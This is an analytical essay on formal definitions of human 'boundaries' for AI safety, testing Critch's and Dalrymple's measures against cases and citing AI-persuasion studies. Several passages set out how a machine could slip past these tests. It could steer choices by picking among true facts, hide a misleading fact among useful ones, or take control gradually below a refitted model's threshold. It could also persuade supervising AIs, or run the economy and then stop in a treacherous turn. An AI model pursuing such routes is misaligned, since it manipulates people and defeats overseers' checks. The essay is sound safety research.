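In one case, you are dying, and someone who has a cure doesn't share it. Dalrymple says this is "definitely not" a crossing, because failing to help isn't a counterfactual impact. Someone in the thread asked whether he was sure even when the disease is about to violate the boundary and the cure would prevent that. His answer holds if the comparison is with doing nothing, since withholding the cure is the same as doing nothing. If the comparison is with giving the cure, withholding it makes the model of a living, deciding person fail completely. Dalrymple's definition doesn't determine which comparison is right. Doing nothing is a reasonable baseline for a rule that only prohibits interference,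 because otherwise every AI system would violate the boundary of everyone it could have saved. But this baseline raises the same problem as the machine that runs Ann's ventilator, since stopping a treatment would count as doing nothing.

The next case is free food that you would have bought anyway. Dalrymple thinks this is probably not a crossing, as long as the food is within the normal range of things people receive and you have the typical amount of control over whether to accept it.

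Prediction error doesn't always reveal whether someone has that control. Suppose the abstract model records only whether Ann eats, and predicts a 90% probability that she will eat when she is hungry and 5% when she is full. A machine that force-feeds her when she is full creates a gap of about 4.3 bits. If it force-feeds her when she is hungry, the gap is only about 0.15 bits, because the model predicted that she would probably eat. She has just as little control in both cases. To detect this, someone would have to test whether she could have refused, or use a more detailed model that includes whether she struggles.

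In the remaining case, someone offers you a bad trade, knowing that you will accept because of an advertisement you have just seen. Dalrymple again says "definitely not", because exploiting a tendency doesn't violate a boundary unless something has corrupted the tendency. If the abstract model predicts that people who have seen such an advertisement will accept, the gap is 0 even if they lose all their savings. His definition covers interference with a person, so it leaves out serious harm that involves no interference.

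His exception for corrupted tendencies is harder to apply. Suppose the advertisement was a new stimulus of the kind described above, which raised Ann's chance of accepting from 10% to 90%. If the model records only her actions, its prediction fails only when somebody makes her an offer. Read literally, the definition then attributes the 2.5 bits to whoever makes the offer, even a shopkeeper who has never heard of the advertisement, and none to whoever designed it. A model that also includes her inclinations would detect the change when she sees the advertisement, but it would need access to her inside state. With a model of actions alone, one machine could change what people are inclined to accept while another made the offers, and the definition would attribute nothing to the first.

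### Whose behaviour counts as typical

Dalrymple repeatedly appeals to what is typical of humans, such as the typical amount of control. This requires choosing which people the model should describe.

Under a model of the average person, unusual people look as if someone had interfered with them. Suppose that only 10% of people would accept an invitation to swim in a freezing lake, but Ben loves cold water and would accept 90% of the time. The invitation causes a gap of 2.5 bits, the same as the stimulus that manipulated Ann, although nobody did more than ask Ben. People with rare illnesses, religious converts and very stubborn people would raise the same problem. An AI system that had to keep the gap small might avoid them, or try to make them more ordinary.

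A separate model for each person would be more accurate, but the AI system would have to study everyone closely to build them. It could also influence the test it had to pass.

Typical treatment may also be bad. If employers in some country routinely give their workers stimulants, a model fitted to those workers predicts drugged behaviour, so giving the drug to one more worker causes little or no gap between predicted and actual behaviour. A model of how people behave when nobody mistreats them would avoid this problem, but someone would first have to decide what counts as mistreatment, which is close to what the definition was supposed to provide.

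Even an accurate model of one person can fail when nobody has interfered. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, derive limits on how well past behaviour can predict what an agent will do in a new environment, assuming that the agent acts on a model of the world. They write about AI systems, but people present the same difficulty. If Ann moves to a country where she doesn't speak the language, we shouldn't expect a model based on her life at home to predict her behaviour well. A large gap between the model's predictions and her behaviour may then be due only to her new situation.

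One participant in the thread under Lakin's post concluded that piercing need not be objective, because it isn't always visible from every perspective. That seems correct for Dalrymple's definition, since two observers with different models of Ann will measure different gaps for the same act. They could still agree on a published model in advance, much as courts use the reasonable-person standard. But by choosing the model they would already settle many of the disputed cases, and counting bits would only apply their agreement.

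### Slow changes and refitted models

A fixed model of a person goes out of date, because people grow up, change jobs and lose interest in things. Refitting the model from time to time keeps it current, but also allows a machine to take control of someone gradually without causing a large gap between the model's predictions and the person's behavior.

Suppose the machine again raises Ann's chance of accepting an offer from 10% to 90%, but now one percentage point at a time, and someone refits the model after each step. Each step causes a gap of less than 0.001 bit. The eighty gaps add up to about 0.03 bit, roughly an eightieth of the 2.5 bits that the same change would cause if made all at once. Halving the step size would roughly halve the total. A limit on the sum of the gaps therefore wouldn't stop the machine, because it can make the sum arbitrarily small by taking smaller steps.

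If nobody refits the model, the gap reaches the full 2.5 bits by the end, however slowly the machine goes. But a model of Ann at 15 would also fail badly when she was 40, even if she had never met a machine. The errors caused by ordinary growing up would hide any further interference.

The word "counterfactually" in Dalrymple's definition suggests a better comparison, between Ann as she is and Ann as she would have become without the machine. This would detect the slow takeover and still allow her to change. But nobody can observe the life she would otherwise have led, and predictions of it become less certain with every year. After twenty years, she could have been leading any of an enormous range of reasonably likely lives, and the machine could choose whichever suited it best. The comparison is much more useful over days or weeks, when people who know her could also check it.

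A practical safeguard might be to keep the old models and compare Ann with those from last week, last year and ten years ago. This would at least reveal any steady drift towards whatever benefits the machine, though somebody would have to judge whether she had chosen it.

### Changes that are surprising but welcome

A change for the better can cause as much prediction error as a change for the worse. Suppose a disease lets only 5% of patients survive the week, and a new drug raises this to 95%. Measured against a model of patients with the disease, withholding the drug from Ann causes no gap, while giving it to her causes a gap of about 3.8 bits, more than the manipulative stimulus caused.

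The result reverses if the model describes healthy people, who have, say, a 99.9% chance of surviving the week. Ann's untreated disease then causes a gap of about 9.2 bits, and the drug reduces it to about 0.2 bit. This fits the idea that the disease broke through her boundary and the drug repaired the damage. But under this model, a permanent disability would also count as damage to repair, even when the person who has it doesn't want to change.

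Education is harder to describe as a repair. If the model gives Ann a 1% chance of understanding a page of Japanese, and she learns the language well enough to raise the chance to 99%, the gap is about 6.5 bits. The obvious answer is to include the ability to learn in the model. The Bayesian reasoner in Critch's illustration of a decision rule stores what it learns, so a rule of that kind predicts that a student will know more after a lesson. A model that also included how quickly people learn languages would predict that Ann could understand the page after several years of classes.

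The model would still assign a low probability to Ann learning the language in a month from an AI tutor. The tutor would score 6.5 bits, even if it only explained things unusually well and Ann had asked for the lessons. Her decision can matter under Critch's distinction between a crossing and a violation, but Dalrymple's definition of piercing does not take it into account.

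## Whether messages that come in through the senses count

An AI tutor teaches Ann Japanese through her eyes and ears, and nearly everything else that changes a person's mind also works through the senses. Critch's definition permits all of it, because perception is the part of the boundary that the environment may act on freely. Ordinary conversation therefore never counts as an attack, but the definition also permits anything a far more capable mind could achieve by talking.

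### Influence without infiltration

Suppose Ann is deciding whether to have an operation, and a machine can show her one of two true statements. The first says that nine in ten patients recover fully, and the second says that one in a hundred dies during the surgery. She will agree to the operation if she reads the first and refuse if she reads the second. The machine shows whichever statement leads to the decision that matches its goal. An observer who doesn't know whether that goal is agreement or refusal considers the two equally likely.

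The machine's goal and Ann's decision then share 1 bit, the most a yes-or-no decision can carry. Yet infiltration is 0 at every tick, as it was when Ann saw the light on the dispenser.

Anything else that affects Ann through perception also scores 0, whatever its effect. This includes a flashing light that gives her an epileptic seizure, if it acts through her eyes. Her decision rule also takes perceptions as an input, so "agree after reading about the recoveries" is part of the rule, and by Critch's definition she has decided for herself, just as a patient does when she follows good advice from her doctor.

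A limit on the number of bits that the machine may send through Ann's senses would not separate manipulation from useful messages. To stop the machine from choosing which of two facts to tell her, the limit would have to be below 1 bit, which would also block an alarm that is as likely to sound as not, since that alarm carries a full bit. A random seven-digit telephone number carries about 23 bits, so a limit that let the machine pass one on would also let it choose among ten million prepared messages. The machine that tried out 1,000 messages on a copy of Ann needed only about 10 bits to pick the one that worked.

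The length of the messages doesn't matter either. Each could be an entire book, since the bits measure only which one is chosen. If everyone already knows that the machine wants the operation to go ahead, its choice of fact carries 0 bits, for the same reason that an attack certain to happen causes no infiltration.

### Nesov's case for taking in nothing

In a comment on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, Vladimir Nesov, a regular contributor to LessWrong, doubted that confining an attacker to the expected channel gives much protection. A computer that accepts data through a single port is safe only if the software behind the port has no exploitable flaw. Engineers can inspect and patch that software, but Nesov points out that humans don't understand their own minds well enough to rule out such flaws.

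Nesov also describes an attack that requires no message. To understand a powerful mind, Ann has to form a model of its thinking. A detailed enough model does some thinking of its own inside her head and could end up steering her. He compares this to piecing together a Trojan (a malicious program that looks harmless) from clues and guesses, then running it on your own computer. No rule about causal influence can prevent this, because nothing forbidden passes from the environment to the inside. The danger seems remote for a human brain, which can't simulate a superior mind in any detail, but it would be more serious for a software agent that could.

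Nesov's practical solution is to live inside a "blind computation", a process that contains only safe things and takes no input, possibly until you have grown enough to handle input. Another commenter replied that only the person inside can reliably prevent such attacks. He answered that if the surroundings are superintelligent and don't already filter what reaches you, the only responsible course might be to take no input at all for a very long time.

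Blindness would prevent anyone from choosing which of two facts Ann learns, but it would also cut her off from her friends and from news of a fire next door. She would also still depend on something outside to keep her alive. Nesov acknowledges that without some "pseudokindness" from the environment, the blind computation doesn't get to run. But an environment with enough pseudokindness to maintain Ann in isolation might also have enough to filter her messages. His solution is most useful against a mind that would leave a sealed room alone but exploit any opening it found, and it's not obvious why a mind would behave like that.

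### The virus and the nutrient

Some cold viruses enter cells through a receptor that the cells use to take in cholesterol. They are an example of a puzzle raised in the comments under *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, which is how to tell a virus from a nutrient without referring to the cell's preferences. The virus and the cholesterol each bind to the receptor, and the cell pulls them inside. If the receptor counts as part of the cell's perception, the cell's decision rule predicts this response, so infiltration is 0 for both and counting bits can't distinguish the virus from the cholesterol.

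Critch's requirement that a living system's decisions keep the system going provides part of an answer. The nutrient helps the cell continue as a cell, while the virus makes it produce more viruses and often kills it, so the two can be distinguished without knowing what the cell wants. But this difference shows only after entry, and some viruses lie dormant for years, so anyone guarding the boundary would have to predict what each thing would do inside. The test would also exclude only those messages that destroy Ann's ability to make decisions. A swindle that takes all her savings leaves that ability intact, so the test would classify it as a nutrient.

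The virus also gets in by resembling something useful. On this view, the human counterpart of this mimicry is deception, which might be definable without a full account of what the victim wants.

People can change whom they listen to much more than cells can change which molecules they admit. A comment under *Boundary Violations vs Boundary Dissolution* (2024) describes membranes as filters that an agent sets for itself, and warns that manipulation can lead the agent to set them to admit harmful things. For example, a machine could use only accurate statements to persuade Ann to trust a source that later misleads her, and that source's messages would pass through a filter she had set herself.

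### Dalrymple on speech and advertising

When asked whether distracting someone by speaking pierces a boundary, Dalrymple answered "probably not". He sees no fundamental difference between sound and touch. He distinguishes influences that use the normal flow of information through the senses from other physical effects that the abstract model of the person leaves out. Sound would pierce the boundary if it went beyond the conditions under which the senses normally operate, or if it caused damage, meaning changes inside the person that don't make sense as changes in a mental state. Dalrymple would therefore count the flashing light that causes a seizure as a crossing, though it scores 0 on Critch's formula.

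Another participant in the thread cared less about whether distraction counts as piercing than about who should prevent it. This participant thought that in everyday cases people should become less distractible, because people who can declare their own boundaries can too easily make unreasonable demands. But society rightly blames someone who blows an airhorn in another person's ear. The advice to become less distractible is sensible among equals, but few people could train themselves to resist a mind that had studied them for years.

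Dalrymple thought that showing someone an advertisement "maybe" violates their boundary. It doesn't if the effect fits a model of how people typically influence one another. An unprecedented *superstimulus*, an artificial stimulus stronger than anything people normally encounter, would violate the boundary. One could detect it by how badly a fixed model of the person predicted her response. But he said the familiar patterns in advertising "are already pretty bad", and called this a weak point of the boundaries concept.

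AI systems make the weakness more pressing. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports experiments in which 2,012 participants each chose a book. Random choice would have produced a sponsored book 20% of the time, but the share who chose one ranged from 22% to 61% across five conditions. If a fair coin had assigned each participant to either the weakest or the strongest condition, the coin flip and whether the chosen book was sponsored would share about 0.11 bit of information, though infiltration would be 0. The strongest condition produces a gap of about 0.5 bit when measured against a model based on the weakest. If every shop adopted the strongest method and someone refitted the model to their customers, the gap would disappear, and Dalrymple's "maybe" would become a "no" only because the practice had spread.

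He concluded that boundaries need additional criteria to prevent psychological harm, including "superpersuasion", and suggested two.

### Forbidding messages altogether

One suggestion is to forbid autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with humans at all. Isolated human-level AIs would examine each action such a system proposed and could reject any they were able to interpret as a message with nontrivial meaning.

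This would prevent the machine from choosing between two facts about Ann's operation. It would also block medical advice, language lessons and any explanation of what the system was about to do. The problem is clearest with warnings. Since Dalrymple doesn't count failing to help as a crossing, a system that foresaw a flood would break the rule by warning the town, but not by saying nothing and letting people drown.

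An exception for a fixed list of alarms would remove the worst of these problems. With 16 standard alarms, each message could carry at most 4 bits, and nobody would have to read anything the system had composed. But a false evacuation order can empty a town, so someone would still have to check that each alarm was true.

It's also unclear what counts as a message. If the system moves its ships out of a harbour, sailors may conclude that a storm is coming, and human-level AIs could easily interpret the move as meaningful. If the AIs rejected every action from which people might learn something, the system could do almost nothing in public. But allowing actions that have another plausible purpose would let the system choose among them for their effect on people.

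The ban can also let harmful signals through. A new sound with no meaning might make people more compliant, and AIs that looked only for meaning would miss it. Dalrymple's piercing test should catch that case, so the ban and the test work better together. Neither reliably stops a meaningful pattern that is too subtle for a human-level reader to recognise. The supervising AIs must also read the proposals, so a persuasive machine could influence them. Isolation limits what a persuaded supervisor can do, but the supervisor can still approve an action that it should have rejected.

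A commenter in the same thread objected that the ban is "probably not on the table", because countries already use such systems in economic warfare and advertisers have a direct incentive to violate people's boundaries. The commenter wanted boundaries to help protect people against anyone who attacks them, not just to restrain systems that comply.

### A test for deception

Dalrymple's other suggestion is a criterion for deception from a writer called Mariven. Mariven (2026), in *A Criteron for Deception*, starts from the observation that most purposeful misrepresentation avoids outright falsehood. Someone who wants to get out of an invitation may make a great deal of a minor errand. Mariven therefore defines deception by its expected effect on the listener. A statement $s$ is deceptive if the speaker expects it to make the listener more surprised to learn the truth:

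$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 q(\omega \mid s)\big] > \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 q(\omega)\big].$$

Here $\omega$ is the true state of the world, and $q$ is the probability the listener assigns to it, before or after hearing $s$. The averages use the speaker's beliefs about the world and about the listener.

For example, suppose a machine is 90% sure that a used car has a faulty gearbox, while Ben considers it equally likely to be faulty or sound. His expected surprise at learning the truth is 1 bit. The machine tells him, truthfully, that the car has a new engine, and expects this to lower his probability of a fault to 20%. His expected surprise is now

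$$0.9\,(-\log_2 0.2) + 0.1\,(-\log_2 0.8) \approx 2.1 \text{ bits},$$

so the machine has deceived him with a true statement. If it had sincerely believed that the gearbox was sound, the same words would have been an honest mistake. The test doesn't require an intention to mislead. This is useful for AI systems, because a system that selects whatever words get people to do what it wants may mislead them without ever representing its words as true or false.

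Mariven rejected a simpler version, which counts a statement as deceptive if the speaker expects it to move the listener's beliefs further from the speaker's own. That would make it deceptive to describe your symptoms to a cardiologist. Suppose you and the doctor both consider ten diagnoses equally likely, and you expect your description to let her settle on one with 90% confidence and be right nine times in ten. Her beliefs would then diverge from yours by about 2.5 bits. But her expected surprise at the truth would fall from 3.3 bits to 0.8, so you would be honest under the better definition.

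An accurate flood warning passes this test easily, and so does good teaching. A simplified lesson usually passes too, if the teacher expects it to bring the student closer to the truth.

Experiments suggest that requiring accuracy can help a lot. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model that argued for or against a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and participants reported more trust in AI after a model had argued for the conspiracy. But instructing the model to provide only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracies (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*).

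Conspiracy theories are an easy case for Mariven's criterion, though, because few true facts support them. Ann's operation is a harder case because both facts about it are true, and each could bring her beliefs closer to the truth than silence would. The criterion permits the machine to show her either one, since it compares a message only with silence and not with the best message available. A stricter rule could require the machine to give whichever answer would most reduce Ann's expected surprise about a question she had asked. The machine's goals would then have no influence on which fact she saw. But this rule would work only when the machine was answering a question, and someone would have to check the machine's estimates.

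Even the stricter rule would miss influence that doesn't work through beliefs. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite an experiment in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people favour a medical treatment when it is described by its survival rate rather than its mortality rate, although the probabilities are identical. A machine could choose between those two descriptions without making Ann's beliefs any less accurate. Dalrymple anticipated part of this problem when he noted that the criterion requires modelling mental states as beliefs about the world, which is not entirely accurate.

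The criterion also allows a machine to hide a small deception among many truths. If it gives Ben the misleading fact about the engine together with a service history that removes 10 bits of uncertainty, his total expected surprise falls by almost 9 bits and the message meets the criterion. A definition by Christian Tarsney, which Thormann (2026) quotes in a talk on AI deception, avoids this by considering one question at a time. A statement is deceptive about that question if it tends to move the listener away from what she would believe under nearly ideal conditions. The definition also covers a machine whose own model of the world is wrong, but someone has to decide which questions matter and what the ideal conditions are.

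The table compares how the tests treat six messages or stimuli, assuming that the piercing test uses a fixed model of ordinary human life.

| What the machine does | Limit on infiltration | Piercing test | Ban on messages | Mariven's criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a correct flood warning | Permits | Permits | Blocks | Permits |
| Teaches Ann Japanese in a month | Permits | Blocks | Blocks | Permits |
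| Picks one of two informative facts to steer her | Permits | Permits | Blocks | Permits |
| Says something true, expecting it to mislead her | Permits | Permits | Blocks | Blocks |
| Hides a misleading fact among many useful ones | Permits | Permits | Blocks | Permits |
| Plays a new, meaningless sound that makes her compliant | Permits | Blocks | Permits | Permits |

No combination of these tests stops the machine from picking the fact that suits it and also lets it warn the town.

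### When other people change what we want

Influence on preferences is harder to judge than influence on beliefs, because there is no truth for a preference to move towards. In Part 3b of his series, published in December 2022, Critch calls the plasticity of preferences a feature of human cooperation rather than a bug. People who want the same things get along more easily, so a group can cooperate better if its members' preferences drift towards one another. He doubts, though, that people do this optimally.

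Critch is struck by how uncontrolled the process is. Moral judgements and preferences "slosh around" between people, much as beliefs do, and yet civilisation works. He compares this to an embryo, whose cells build a body although each is little more than a bag of water and protein. The biologist Michael Levin studies how cells cooperate by opening channels to their neighbours. Critch hopes that the pattern of opening and closing these boundaries might suggest when people should let others influence what they want. He doesn't yet have rules for this, and the comparison doesn't supply any. Evolution selected an embryo's cells to build one body together, which is not true of Ann and a machine.

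Plasticity also has a different effect when only one side is plastic. Suppose two people start at 0 and 100 on some scale of opinion, and in each conversation both move a tenth of the way towards the other. They will end up close to 50. If Ann starts at 0 and talks to a machine that stays at 100, each conversation still moves her a tenth of the way towards the other side, as one with a friend would, but they don't reach a compromise. She will be at about 88 after 20 conversations and will keep approaching 100.

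People seem to be easier to persuade when they think they are talking to a machine, because they expect it not to change its mind. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to another participant and others to an AI, but in both cases a language model wrote the replies and argued against their initial position. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, many people said that an AI cannot really hold an opinion or that its position is fixed in advance, so they saw little point in trying to change it.

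Kanwal and Tran propose treating alignment as the problem of governing how AI systems change human preferences over time. They argue that people construct many preferences through interaction, and that even asking people what they want affects the answer. An AI system that deals with people therefore could not leave their preferences unchanged. Kanwal and Tran want changes in values to be coherent, endorsed on reflection, grounded in knowledge, bounded against manipulation and empowering. These are sensible aims, but ruling out manipulation requires saying what it is, which a definition of boundaries was supposed to help do. A machine that can change what a person wants may also be able to change what they endorse on reflection.

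They also cite research showing that people tend to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak. A machine that tipped Ann's decision on something she hardly cared about might therefore also affect what she wanted next time. This makes small, frequent influences more worrying than they would be for their immediate effects alone.

### How far AI conversation moves people

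The largest study of how AI persuades is Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In it, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by about 8.3 points compared with a control group. Telling them to concentrate on facts and evidence increased this to 10.6 points. Among people who had talked to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained a month later.

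The study found little sign that any psychological technique was especially persuasive. Giving the models details about the participant added only about 0.4 points of persuasion on average, and some techniques from the psychology of persuasion, such as recasting an issue in moral terms, did worse than the plain instruction. Including more information did help, and each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

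Hackenburg and colleagues also tested a method close to the machine that tries out messages on a copy of Ann. They trained a second model to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind, generated at least 12 possible replies at every turn, and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. A choice among 12 replies can carry up to about 3.6 bits. The method added 2.3 points to the effect of openly available models and about 0.6 points to that of commercial ones. Their predictor was far cruder than an accurate copy of a person, so the result doesn't show how much a better predictor could add.

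More recent systems can persuade people better than skilled humans can. Hackenburg, Wagner, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with laypeople, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters, in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI systems were more persuasive even when the experts chose their own issues, prepared in advance and could win £1,000. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, puts the AI systems' lead over the debaters and canvassers at about 5 points. After coaching, however, the experts could match an AI that was limited to human writing speed and length. The advantage thus seems to come from producing more information faster rather than from finding words that no human could have found.

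Two survey experiments in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) also found that seven leading models changed political attitudes more than standard campaign advertisements did. Dalrymple's ban on communication would cover only autonomous superhuman systems, but ordinary chatbots already exceed human experts at political persuasion.

Persuasion effects are much smaller in everyday use. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots for eight weeks. One chatbot secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. A single openly persuasive conversation at the end of eight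 weeks with an unmodified chatbot moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force people into such a conversation. Tadepalli also finds no evidence of superhuman persuasion in the real world, although every political campaign could use the technology.

Even the 21-point shift reflects far less control than the machine had over Ann's operation. Suppose a fair coin flip determined who had the persuasive conversation, and support for the policy was 40% without it and 61% with it. The coin flip and each person's answer would share only about 0.03 bits of information, compared with 1 bit in Ann's case.

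*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that process by deceiving them. By this standard, much of what the political experiments measured looks like ordinary persuasion, only unusually fast. But when told to use facts, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, about one every twenty seconds over nine minutes. Few people could check claims at that rate, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

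None of these studies found a message that takes control of nearly everyone who reads it, which is what Nesov fears. They tested systems much weaker than the ones he has in mind, and researchers could not ethically search for such a message by trying candidates on people. The experiments also limited what the systems could do besides talk. Kalla's chatbot had to wait for the policy to come up in conversation, but a machine that arranged Ann's days could make sure the policy came up.

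## Controlling a person's surroundings without touching the person

A machine could control much of Ann's life without sending her a message, by deciding which doors open for her, what the shops near her sell and who lives next door. In Critch's definition, the environment is everything outside Ann's boundary, including her kitchen, her street and her friends, and it may act on itself freely. Rearranging her surroundings is therefore not infiltration, regardless of how it affects her.

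Suppose a fair coin decides whether a machine destroys all the food Ann could reach. If it does, she sees that her cupboard is empty. She learns this through her eyes, so infiltration is 0. It stays at 0 during the weeks she starves, because anyone who knows the present state of her body can predict that she will be a little weaker at the next tick, and knowing that the shops are empty doesn't improve that prediction.

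Eating can score worse than starving. Suppose the model counts the lining of Ann's gut as part of her inside, and a loaf has a 50% chance of containing added iron that she can't taste. Eating the loaf then causes 1 bit of infiltration, and not eating it causes none.

Air is different because it enters Ann whether or not she does anything. People barely notice a shortage of oxygen, since the urge to breathe comes mainly from carbon dioxide. If Ann's lungs count as part of her inside, and a coin flip determines whether a machine lowers the oxygen in her room until she faints, infiltration is 1 bit. Critch's formula therefore makes a strange distinction for a safety rule, since it detects suffocation but not starvation.

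### Food, concrete and the prisoner

Dalrymple's definition, which is based on whether an act makes an ordinary model of the person predict less accurately, gives a different pattern of answers. In the thread under *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, he says that destroying all of someone's food without touching the person's body is "almost surely not" a crossing, but that enclosing an occupied house in concrete "probably" is.

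He gives the second answer because people can typically get from one nearby street to another with a few simple actions, and the abstract model includes this ability. Suppose the model gives Ann a 95% chance of reaching the next street when she tries. If concrete makes failure certain, the gap between the model and what happens is $\log_2(1/0.05)$, or about 4.3 bits.

But people can also typically get a meal with a few simple actions. If the model gives Ann a 95% chance of eating within a day of deciding to, destroying the food causes the same gap of 4.3 bits. The two answers differ only because the model includes where people are but not whether they can find food. Dalrymple's definition doesn't require that choice, though he may have good reasons for it.

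He adds that if someone is already effectively imprisoned, more concrete creates no additional prediction error. This follows from comparing what happens with what would have happened otherwise. Ann couldn't leave even without the second layer, so adding it doesn't change whether she can leave.

If an act causes a crossing only when it makes a difference to the outcome, the answer depends on how far ahead we compare outcomes. If Ann is already walled in and somebody is going to break through the wall tomorrow, adding a second wall today makes no difference tonight but a large one tomorrow. The answer also depends on what everyone else does. Suppose two machines wall up Ann's house on the same day, one building an inner wall and the other an outer wall. Either wall alone would have trapped her, so neither act makes a difference, and by this test neither machine causes a crossing even though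 Ann is trapped.

The Shapley value, which Critch uses to divide control over a feature of the boundary, could divide the blame here. Each wall causes 4.3 bits of error by itself and none when the other already stands, so each machine's share is the average, about 2.2 bits. But under the same method, a builder who repairs the outer wall of a lawful prison would get half the blame for every prisoner's confinement, so somebody has to decide which walls to treat as given.

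### An AI system that runs the economy and then stops

The baseline matters far more in a case that a commenter raises under Lakin's *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*. An AI system automates the entire economy, waits until humanity can no longer run civilisation by itself, and then suddenly stops maintaining the systems that keep people alive. The commenter says this would count as respecting human boundaries, though it would also be an "evil treacherous turn".

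Each step seems to pass Dalrymple's test. People can refuse what the system gives them, and nobody forces farmers to retire or students to choose other subjects. If nobody trains new farmers, and the existing ones have evenly spread ages and 40-year careers, half will be gone after 20 years and all after 40. The final step is an omission, which Dalrymple doesn't count as a crossing.

According to a reply in the same thread, the rule still covers this case if the system promised to support people. They planned their lives around that promise, so breaking it takes something from them, much as theft does. This is a reasonable moral view, but it depends on what the system promised and wouldn't apply to a system that promised nothing. An observer also couldn't detect the promise by counting the bits that cross anyone's skin.

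It works better to compare the system's whole course of action, rather than just its final step, with a world in which it had never taken over the economy. In that world people would still be growing food. Such long comparisons were a problem earlier because nobody knows how a person's life would otherwise have gone, and a machine can use that uncertainty to hide harm. The uncertainty hardly matters here, because almost no plausible history without the system ends with everyone starving at once. Comparing whole courses of action therefore seems well suited to catastrophes, but it's much less useful for subtle harm.

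The test would still come too late if it applied only after the system had stopped. For it to prevent anything, someone would have to predict that the system would stop, or notice decades earlier that people were losing the ability to manage without it.

The commenter concludes more broadly that no finite set of prohibitions can ensure humanity's survival. One example can't establish that, but it shows that a prohibition on interfering with people doesn't address their dependence on whoever supplies them.

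### Cederborg's argument about Steve

Thomas Cederborg makes a more radical objection, also in the thread under *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*. Suppose a boundary protects a man called Steve so well that an AI system can neither affect anything he does or experiences nor read anything inside him. Cederborg argues that the system can still hurt Steve by creating minds that he would care about and making them suffer. The system doesn't tell Steve about these minds, so nothing inside his boundary changes.

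The system has to know which minds Steve would care about, but it doesn't need to scan him. It can use the memories of Bob, who wants to hurt Steve and knew him before the system existed. Steve revealed what Bob knows through his own words and actions, so exfiltration is 0 as well. The scheme also involves no threat or negotiation.

Whether this harms Steve depends on whether events that a person never learns about can be bad for that person. Many people think they can, and would say that a man whose children die in a distant country is worse off even if he never finds out. Others would say that only the children are worse off.

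The thread also contains more ordinary examples, such as killing someone's family. A rule that protects everyone already forbids that, because it violates the family members' own boundaries. The created minds are harder to protect with such a rule. A mind has no boundary to cross before the system creates it, and if it suffers from its first moment because of how the system built it, its boundary may never be crossed. Cederborg's example therefore shows a gap in the protection of new minds, even to readers who doubt that it harms Steve.

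He acknowledges that designers could patch this hole but doesn't expect patches to be enough. A system much cleverer than its designers will find ways to hurt Steve that they can't imagine, just as it might escape from a box after people had closed every exit they knew of. He concludes that Steve needs protection earlier, when the system acquires its preferences about him. Steve's boundary has to cover the choice of those preferences, so that Steve has meaningful influence over it.

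Cederborg's argument covers only a powerful system that acts on its own, takes its goals from billions of people by the same rules for each, and gives everyone the same kind of boundary. He worries that a small group of fanatics could then determine what the system wants to do to Steve. Ordinary voting would give Steve little influence over this. If a billion other people each voted by tossing a fair coin, his vote would break a tie about once in 40,000 elections. To have real influence, he would need extra weight on his preferences about himself.

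The claim about patches is convincing when the protection is a list of prohibited methods. It's less convincing when designers can prove that no available plan has a given effect, because a proof covers plans that nobody has thought of. But the proof holds only within a model of the world, and a clever attacker would look for ways the world differs from the model. Steve's protection would therefore depend on how accurate the model's physics and psychology are.

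The next step is weaker, because even if a hostile system will always get through, something other than Steve's boundary could prevent the system from becoming hostile. Designers might build a system that does only narrow tasks and has no preferences about individuals, or rule out in advance any goal of hurting someone. Cederborg would answer that in his situation the goals come from billions of people. Even then, his argument shows only that a boundary must meet his condition to protect Steve reliably by itself, and leaves open whether Steve could be safe in some other way.

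Cederborg is clearly right that the condition isn't sufficient. A system whose goal is to cover all farmland with solar panels could starve Steve without having any preference about him. In Cederborg's milder example, Steve may care deeply about how an AI system treats a historical monument, and a system that bears him no ill will may treat it differently than he wants.

The monument example also shows why Cederborg doesn't simply extend Steve's boundary to everything he cares about. Other people may want something incompatible done with the same monument, so the extended boundaries would conflict. Giving each person influence over preferences about themselves seems to avoid this when each preference is about one person, but some preferences are about two. For example, Ann may want the system to keep Steve away from her house because he has attacked her before. If Steve could veto that preference,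 Ann would lose her protection. "Meaningful influence" is weaker than a veto, but someone must then decide how much Steve's influence counts against Ann's.

Cederborg proposes using the condition to reject designs that clearly fail it, but not to approve designs that pass. That is a sensible use for a necessary condition. Critch's and Dalrymple's formal definitions would both fail it, because neither covers how an AI system gets its goals.

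### Guaranteeing air, water and food

Dalrymple doesn't expect his definition to cover starvation. In the same answer about food, he says a safety agenda also needs a few constructive goals, such as clean water, sustenance and a breathable atmosphere. The system must bring these about, which the rule about boundaries doesn't require because it only prohibits actions.

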